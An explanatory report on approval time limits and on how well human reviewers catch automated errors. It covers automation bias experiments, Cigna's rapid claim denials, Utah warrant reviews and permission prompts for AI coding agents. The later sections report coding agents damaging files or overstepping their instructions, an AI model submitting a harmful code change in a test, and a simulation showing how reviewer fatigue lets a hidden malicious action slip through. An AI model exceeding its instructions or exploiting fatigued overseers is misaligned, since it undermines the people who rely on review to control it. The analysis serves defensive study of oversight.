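The agency explained why it had limits better than it explained their length. It described them as checkpoints at which staff must contact the responsible physician or another authorised practitioner. The limits do not set how long the restraint should last. If a patient calms down after 20 minutes, staff must release him, even if the order allows four hours. NursingCenter's *Pocket Card Restraint Use in the Hospital* (2025) lists the same maximums and also rules out standing orders and orders to restrain a patient "as needed".

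Renewal can be less demanding than the short periods suggest. A nurse may reassess the patient and obtain a renewal by telephone, so an adult's order could be renewed five times before a physician or other authorised practitioner had to assess the patient in person at 24 hours. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Time Limits* requires an examination and second opinion from another practitioner at that stage. Someone who did not make the original decision may find it easier to say that it was wrong.

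The current text in CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* allows a search warrant to stay valid for up to 14 days. The limit used to be ten days, which the counting method could stretch to 14. When rule-makers simplified the counting, the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2008) recommended 14 days as roughly equivalent to the old period. The number also fitted a rule of thumb that favoured multiples of seven. The committee noted that complex searches might need more time and that courts often set shorter periods because evidence can go stale, but it did not try to measure how quickly that happens.

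Courts do not always enforce the deadline strictly. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Meamen Nyah (8th Cir. 2019)* (2019) describes an appeal over photographs from a man's Facebook account. The court allowed the evidence despite a breach of the 14-day rule, because there were still grounds for the search after the deadline. That reasoning is sensible if a deadline exists only to prevent the use of stale evidence, but it also gives officers less reason to respect the deadline, since they can argue afterwards that nothing had changed. A benefits office that let staff use expired approvals on this basis would soon have no time limit.

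A wiretap keeps collecting information for as long as its approval lasts, so a longer approval is more intrusive. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state law that allowed up to two months of eavesdropping. The Court compared this to a series of searches based on a single showing of grounds, and objected that officers could get an extension without showing that they still had grounds. Federal wiretap law, in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, now requires a new application and new findings for each extension. It limits every order to the time necessary, up to 30 days, but the text includes no reason for the 30-day maximum.

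The 30-day limit on a wiretap order starts when officers first intercept a communication or ten days after the order, whichever comes first. An order could therefore remain in use until 40 days after the judge signed it, based on evidence that was even older. But a federal court applied the 30-day limit strictly in 1999 and excluded evidence from the 31st day, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Gangi* (1999).

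In practice, the maximum has become the normal period. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* gives an average of 30 days for original orders and 30 for extensions. Since no original order may exceed 30 days, almost all must have been at or very near the limit, even though federal law requires judges to allow no more time than necessary. Judges granted 1,242 extensions that year, and the longest federal wiretap lasted 330 days. According to U.S. Courts, one New York order that ended in 2024 ran for 683 days after 24 extensions. Those extensions may all have been justified, but the 30-day limit only requires someone to make the case again every month and clearly doesn't keep wiretaps short. An office that sets a seven-day maximum for its approvals should expect most to last seven days, unless its software calculates a shorter period for each case.

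### Aviation puts the burden on the applicant

Aviation regulators take a different approach to the software tools that manufacturers use when certifying aircraft. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarises the industry standard, DO-330, in three cases. If a company reuses an approved tool with the same version, requirements and operating environment, the approval remains valid. If only the environment changes, the approval lapses unless the company shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's operating requirements still apply. If the tool changes, the company must have it approved again, but an impact analysis can limit the work to the parts the change affects.

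Whether a certification stays valid after a change depends on whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the certification's purpose. A tiny change in the code may break that link, while a large change to the tool's menus may not. The company has to show that the link still holds, and the regulator does not have to prove that the change was harmful.

The benefits office could treat standing approvals the same way. If its supplier released a new version of the matching software, the old approval would be suspended until someone had analysed the change. If the office began using the same version for a different benefit, managers would have to show that the approval still applied. The second case is easy to miss because the software hasn't changed.

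Zietsman also proposes ending an approval when one of its assumptions stops being true, even if no event has occurred. An example is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose safety case assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. At the benefits office, the death-register approval might assume that the register identifies people correctly. Staff could write that assumption into the approval and test it each month on a sample of records. Zietsman considers this kind of limit less developed than time and event limits, since someone has to identify the assumptions and decide how much deviation from each to allow.

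Few organisations seem to set such limits for AI. Zietsman had language models score 34 documents that govern AI systems, such as standing instructions for software agents. The models found none that stated when it would expire or need review. The sample is small and Zietsman designed the scoring system, but checking for an expiry condition takes less judgement than most measures of quality do.

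## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

People who check a machine's output catch some of its mistakes but miss many, even when they are experts with the evidence in front of them. Researchers can measure this by planting errors themselves.

### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and brings together complacency and automation bias, which earlier researchers had usually studied separately.

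Complacency means monitoring an automated system too loosely. It arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, such as a reviewer approving a wrong suspension. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, such as a caseworker overlooking an overpayment that the software didn't flag. A sign-off requirement wouldn't catch that overpayment, because there is no proposal to sign.

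Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that attention plays a central part in both. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The EU's AI Act aims to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but knowing about the problem does not seem to be enough to avoid it.

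Long experience does help people catch a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

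| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its radiologists only on such cases would have seen little reason to prefer the experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, so the percentages don't apply directly to a working product.

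### A heart-sound system that gradually failed

A machine can also get worse while people are using it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice. Each of 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half of the sounds were abnormal, and participants could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

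The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of it on the screen came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something had broken.

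The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI alone would have scored 90% in the first block, so the physicians rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. In the last block, the AI was wrong every time, so always contradicting it would have scored 100%. Random guessing would have averaged 50%.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the human and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. The physicians missed the first standard while the AI was working well. Once it began to fail, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians judging without it.

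The benefits office could easily fail to meet the first standard too. Suppose its reviewers catch 12 of the 20 wrong suspensions each day but also reject 19 (5%) of the 380 correct ones. The office would then make 27 wrong decisions a day, compared with 20 if it always followed the software. It might still prefer this result, since a wrong suspension usually does more harm than a wrong payment. But an office that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate how much they help.

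Few participants realised that the system was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned its declining reliability unprompted, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system went from nearly always right to always wrong. An organisation therefore can't count on its reviewers to report a malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect one, because they can track results across many patients.

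The experiment has limits. Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, and nearly half the sample had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. Participants could not examine a patient or see other clinical information. The system collapsed within 40 cases, and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. At work, tiredness and time pressure would probably make the task harder.

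### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

One popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to their own view before they see the machine's answer, so that the answer can't shape it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by having half their participants classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, then letting them change their classification.

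Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. With only 24 people in each group and a gap of little more than one recording per person, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it offers no dependable protection.

The accuracy of participants' first judgements did not fall significantly across the four blocks, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. The mismatched sounds and pictures in the last block are unlikely to explain this fully, because participants faced the same mismatch when they made their first judgements.

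Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the system, which may explain why some gave up correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. If so, the usual reason for asking reviewers to decide first, that they might otherwise never form a view, is incomplete, because these participants formed a view and then deferred.

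A second trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), also found no clear overall benefit from having physicians answer before they see the AI's analysis. The 70 US physicians worked on written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other answered first. Both groups also got a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

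Physicians scored 75% on average without AI, 82% when they answered before the AI, and 85% when the AI answered first. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher.

This trial provides weaker evidence about how well people catch errors, because the researchers did not plant any. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it would usually score higher. Among the physicians who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12.

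The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received the physician's answer first, but only 3% of the time when it had gone first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the physician's view. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to withhold each from the other party until both are recorded.

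The benefits office would find it hard to hide the software's answer from reviewers. A reviewer receives a file only when the software has proposed a suspension, so she knows the answer before she opens it. The office would have to mix in claims that the software had not flagged, and reviewers, who have 3.6 minutes per case, would spend some of their time on claims that needed no decision. Asking reviewers for their own view first might still be useful in other ways. Schlicker and colleagues think it may preserve reviewers' skills, and it would give the office a record of how often reviewers change their minds.

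### Overseers and discriminatory recommendations

Lawmakers also expect human overseers to correct software that discriminates. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a 2023 experiment on hiring and lending, for which they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

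The "applicants" were 528 members of the public, who had earlier done as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality and a "generic" one that took them into account. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

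Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with an AI also saw its grades for every characteristic. The researchers told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They tended to favour women when they worked without AI. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the discriminatory one. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. The professionals also overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, including one for applicants from their own country.

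Gaudeul and colleagues argue that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

This result shows that the override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers change or reject, is not enough to judge a review. These professionals disagreed with the AI too often to be called a rubber stamp, but the discriminatory AI still biased their choices. An auditor would have had to compare outcomes for men and women to detect that bias.

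Participants in the experiment had little reason to correct discrimination. The researchers paid them according to how well the applicant they chose had performed and did not reward fairness, and the discriminatory models were more accurate in the researchers' checks (about 91% against 85% for hiring). Participants also could not interview anyone or seek more information. But real employers pay for performance too. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer and did not say they were willing to challenge its guidelines.

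The interviewees also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab, part of the Joint Research Centre, recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). It concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

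In a University of Washington experiment, people's choices of job candidates mirrored the bias in a simulated AI's recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. The recommendations were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

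The two experiments may have produced different results because of what else participants had to go on. The European professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, so they had grounds to disagree with the AI. When candidates were equally qualified, the recommendation could easily decide the choice. If this is right, reviewers are most easily swayed in close cases, where an organisation most needs a second opinion.

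### Why people miss rare errors

In most of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than the benefits office's software, which is wrong in 5% of its proposals. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, so the software's lower error rate doesn't necessarily make the office's task easier.

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual searches, in which people look for a target among other items. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts that people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half the searches, and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1%. Researchers have since found the same pattern with baggage scans, mammograms and road hazards. Trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too.

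One reason people miss rare targets is that they start to answer faster when they seldom find anything. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that in many of the resulting misses, the searcher had recognised the target but had already given the usual answer. Many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last response. Lapses of attention also cause misses. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of the displays contained a target, and traced most misses of the rare targets to wandering thoughts.

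The benefits office could easily address the first cause by letting a reviewer withdraw her approval if she realises a moment later that it was a mistake. It is harder to stop her mind from wandering, especially late in a long queue.

The office's 5% error rate lies between the two rates in Wolfe's experiments. If its reviewers missed 7% of the 20 wrong suspensions each day, one or two would get through; if they missed 30%, six would. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of cases or fewer. At 40%, eight wrong suspensions would get through each day.

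These are rough guides, because reading a file is different from scanning a picture. A reviewer has minutes and can reason about what she reads. But she has a disadvantage that Wolfe's searchers did not, because she starts out knowing that the software recommended stopping the payment.

The overall error rate may also matter less than the rate of each kind of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game, rather than a controlled experiment, in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At the benefits office, reviewers might become good at spotting a common mistake, such as a claimant confused with someone of the same name, but still miss the worker who received two months'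 wages at once if such cases came up only a few times a month.

More accurate software therefore makes review less productive, though fewer people are harmed. In 1,000 of Wolfe's searches, people would find 465 targets and miss 35 if half the searches contained a target, but would find seven and miss three if only 1% did. If the benefits office's supplier cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, the software would propose four wrong suspensions a day. Reviewers who missed 30% of them would let about one through, and the office would spend 24 hours of staff time each day catching the other three.

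*Individual differences* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues later tried several obvious ways to improve detection, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, and it also led to more false alarms. The failure of paired searching casts some doubt on rules that rely on a second signature, though two people may do better searching separately than together.

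### Experiments in which review improved

Reviewers do better when they have evidence that does not come from the system they are checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations for each case, but the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the recommendations for three of them.

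As in the heart-sound study, one group saw a figure for the machine's accuracy, in this case ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. These physicians also saw a numerical rating and a red, amber or green signal for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from an average across three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

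Qazi and colleagues tested the two additions together, so we can't tell from their trial which one helped. The signal for each case seems the likelier cause, since participants in the heart-sound study also had an overall accuracy figure, with no obvious benefit. A reviewer can use an overall figure to judge how far to trust the system on average, and a case-by-case signal to decide which cases to check closely. But several models can share a blind spot, and a reviewer who approves everything marked green is still trusting a machine, just a different one.

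Feedback and incentives can also help. Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In a later experiment with 450 people, half earned a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost, this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%.

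That is a large improvement, but people still accepted most of the wrong advice. The researchers also combined the money with the feedback. Immediate feedback is possible only when someone already knows the answer, and the benefits office usually learns of a wrong suspension weeks later, if the claimant appeals. If she doesn't, it may never learn of it. The office could at least tell reviewers how appeals against their own decisions turned out.

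Another way to give quick feedback is to plant cases with known answers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found that people missed fewer rare targets when the researchers mixed such cases in with the others and told people how they had done. The benefit depended on how often the planted cases contained the same kind of target, so the benefits office would need to plant cases that cover many kinds of error.

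Outside these experiments, a human reviewer also stopped a harmful code change that an AI model submitted in a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. One case isn't enough to estimate how many such changes reviewers would catch.

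## What happens to review when there is too much to approve?

When reviewers have more decisions than they can read, they tend to spend very little time on each and approve nearly all of them. Records from an insurer, a court system and a coding tool show this happening at work, where reviewers face targets and queues that most experiments leave out. The records seldom show how many of the decisions were wrong, so they are better evidence of how fast reviewers work than of how often they make mistakes.

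### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to refuse payment for tests and treatments. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's PXDX software (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checked each claim against a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepted a given test. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took 10 seconds.

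One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At the benefits office's pace of 3.6 minutes each, the same work would have taken 7,260 hours, or more than 1,200 six-hour working days.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody was refused care. But it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed PXDX claims. He said this while defending the system, which makes his account more credible.

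Cigna had designed the process so that these doctors would not need to read the files; they had not been worn down by a growing queue. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A proper review could have cost more than that, so many of these denials would have saved money only if nobody reviewed them.

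Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

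### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients who sued Cigna later in 2023 had health plans that said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. They alleged that the directors took no part in reviewing claims, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Cigna argued that it had followed the plans because its doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). His decision rests on the wording of the plans, so it would help less where a rule required only a signature.

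The ruling allowed part of the case to continue but did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. Drozd dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PXDX had not handled their claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". It admitted using the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary and to help pay for cheap, common ones.

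No trial is likely before late 2027. The two sides are still gathering evidence, and Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August. The filing also mentions a second class action over PXDX, in Connecticut.

### Search warrants in Utah

Reviewers can also approve quickly when the request comes from a person instead of software. In Utah, a police officer who wants to search a home files a sworn statement electronically, and a judge reads it and approves or rejects the warrant.

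*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed more than 33,000 warrant applications, using the system's records of when a judge opened each request and when the judge approved it. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. They approved 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (UConn Today, 2026) reports that the study covered March 2017 to January 2020 and that judges approved more than 3,000 warrants in under a minute.

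The approval rate alone proves little, since police may have learned to send only requests that judges will accept. The review times are more worrying. After accounting for the length and complexity of the documents, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges approved many warrants without reading them carefully or in full. The researchers also read a random sample of warrants and found some in which the review had clearly failed.

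The Utah Judiciary disputes the findings. It said in a statement that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had not made its suggested corrections (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). Its own data gave an average of about 12 minutes per warrant.

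An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. If a judge spent three minutes on each of nine warrants and 93 minutes on a tenth, the average would be 12. Earlier figures from the same system show a similar gap between the average and the typical review. Utah Public Radio reported an average of about eight minutes for nearly 9,400 warrants approved in the year from April 2017, although judges approved nearly 60% of them in less than three minutes. Short reviews matter even when others are long, because an hour spent on one warrant does not protect a person whose home is searched after a 30-second review of another. The judiciary's average therefore does not refute the study, though its other complaints may still be justified.

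Court officials have offered innocent explanations for some of the fastest approvals. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) described a judge who took 26 seconds to approve the search of a massage parlour, though the request included a nine-page statement. Officials said that a judge may already have read and rejected an earlier version, or that an officer may have filed several requests containing the same facts. The first explanation can't account for all the fast approvals, because 10% of warrants took a minute or less and judges approved only about 5% of applications on a later attempt. The second could account for more of them. An organisation that times its reviewers should therefore group related cases before it accuses anyone of not reading them.

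Rushed warrant review predates electronic filing. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings, and the median proceeding lasted two minutes and 12 seconds.

### Officials who rarely change a rating

Several European governments have asked officials to check computer-generated ratings of people, but the officials have seldom changed them. Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that someone who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's rating in about 95% of cases. In 2021, the newspaper La Vanguardia reported that prison staff in Catalonia changed about 3% of the ratings from RisCanvi, which predicts reoffending.

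Poland's system sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Job-centre clerks could change a profile, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to figures publicised by the digital-rights group Panoptykon. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

Automation bias may explain part of this, but so may a lack of time, fear of a supervisor's reaction, or ratings that were nearly always right.

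### Permission prompts for AI agents

Software developers now face approval requests many times a day. Coding agents are AI programs that edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission first. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 agent products. One request to reorganise code can produce dozens of permission prompts.

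Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and describe the work in terms the developer cares about, while a prompt may show only a line of code. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer may reject a safe plan just to get a better one, but it suggests that the people who approve nearly every prompt will push back when they have something they can judge.

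Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

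The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully the more of them they face. However, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, and rest breaks would not have prevented them, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

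Anthropic published these results to promote auto mode. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have checked less carefully than developers whose own files were at risk. Even so, many real users avoid some of the prompts. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active command-line users had written rules that approve some commands automatically.

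*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents some of the consequences. It covers 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports fell into both groups. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever setup.py contains.

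Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent, uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. Their reports can't show how common this is, because people rarely report accidents that a prompt prevented. But the finding suggests showing reviewers what a decision will do, rather than just asking them to concentrate. At the benefits office, "Suspend: income mismatch" is as opaque as the command. "Stop £410 on Friday; two payslips arrived yesterday, unread" would show the reviewer where to look.

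### A model of limited attention

If each approval request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about fewer actions could make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. An automated guard scores 125 actions that a coding agent might take, sends those above a chosen risk score to a human, and lets the rest go ahead.

The simulated human starts out perfect and then tires:

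```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))
```

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions she can review before her attention starts to fade. Each review beyond that lowers her chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she would catch a dangerous action 60% of the time at 45 reviews and 20% of the time at 65 or more.

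A dangerous action can get through if the guard passes it without human review, or if the reviewer approves it because she is tired. Sending her more actions reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second. Turan tried different cut-off scores to find the best balance.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
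|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, sending 64–72% of the actions to the human was safer than sending all of them. The failure rates are high partly because Turan chose mostly difficult cases, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous.

This is a simulation. Turan did not measure any human reviewers and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that a fresh reviewer never errs. If reviewers miss most dangerous commands from the start, keeping them fresh helps less.

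The result also depends on the order of review, because in the model harmless actions do damage by tiring the reviewer before a dangerous one arrives. If she took the riskiest actions first, reviewing everything could not be worse than stopping early, since even at her most tired she would catch 20% of the remaining dangerous actions. The benefits office could sort its cases this way because it has the whole day's list in advance, but a coding agent's actions arrive one at a time.

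In the same model, an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attacker's chance stayed at zero until there were about 100 harmless actions.

### More time for fewer cases at the benefits office

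With its current staff, the benefits office can spend 3.6 minutes on each of the 400 cases, or six minutes on each of 240 cases, which would be long enough to find and read a scanned payslip. Under the second option, the other 160 suspensions would go ahead without review.

Whether this stops more wrong suspensions depends on how much the extra time helps and how well the office chooses the 240 cases. If reviewers catch 60% of errors in 3.6 minutes and 80% in six, reviewing everything stops 12 of the 20 wrong suspensions. Reviewing only 240 cases stops more than 12 only if those cases include more than 15 of the 20, since 80% of 15 is also 12.

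| Wrong suspensions among the 240 reviewed | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (cases chosen at random) | 9.6 | 10.4 |
| 15 | 12 | 8 |
| 18 | 14.4 | 5.6 |

Choosing cases at random would make things worse. If six minutes raised the catch rate only to 70%, the reviewed group would have to include at least 18 of the 20 errors for the office to catch more than before. In general, selective review catches more errors only if the share of errors sent for review, multiplied by the new catch rate, exceeds the old catch rate.

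The software's confidence may be a poor guide to which cases need human review. It could be very high for the worker who received two months' wages at once, because her recorded income really had doubled. The office would do better to choose cases by signs that the software doesn't use, such as an unread document in the file or a claimant who shares a name with someone else.

Reviewers could also still check every case but spend more time on the riskiest. They might spend six minutes on each of the 160 riskiest cases and two on each of the other 240, which would take the same total time. Two minutes may be too short for a meaningful review, so the office would have to find out whether reviewers caught anything in that time.

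### The cases that nobody reviews

Reviewing fewer cases means that some people lose their protection. Even if the office sent 18 of the 20 errors to a reviewer, the other two claimants would certainly lose their payments, whereas before, each had a 60% chance that someone would notice the error. They would be worse off so that other people could get a better review, and they would not have been asked. The 160 unreviewed suspensions would also be solely automated, so they would need their own legal basis.

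Turan's results partly support the objection. On these difficult cases, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one to the human. Reviewers may also disagree about which cases are risky. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different kinds of reviewer, and the three agreed only moderately.

One reply is that human approval gave little protection to begin with, and that a machine can do better. Anthropic took this view when it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Months earlier, Wang and colleagues had found that none of the 21 products they studied relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with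 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

That reply applies to people who were clicking without reading. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the agent's instructions. Anthropic acknowledged that switching to auto mode could be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A second program would also leave a claimant without a human decision-maker.

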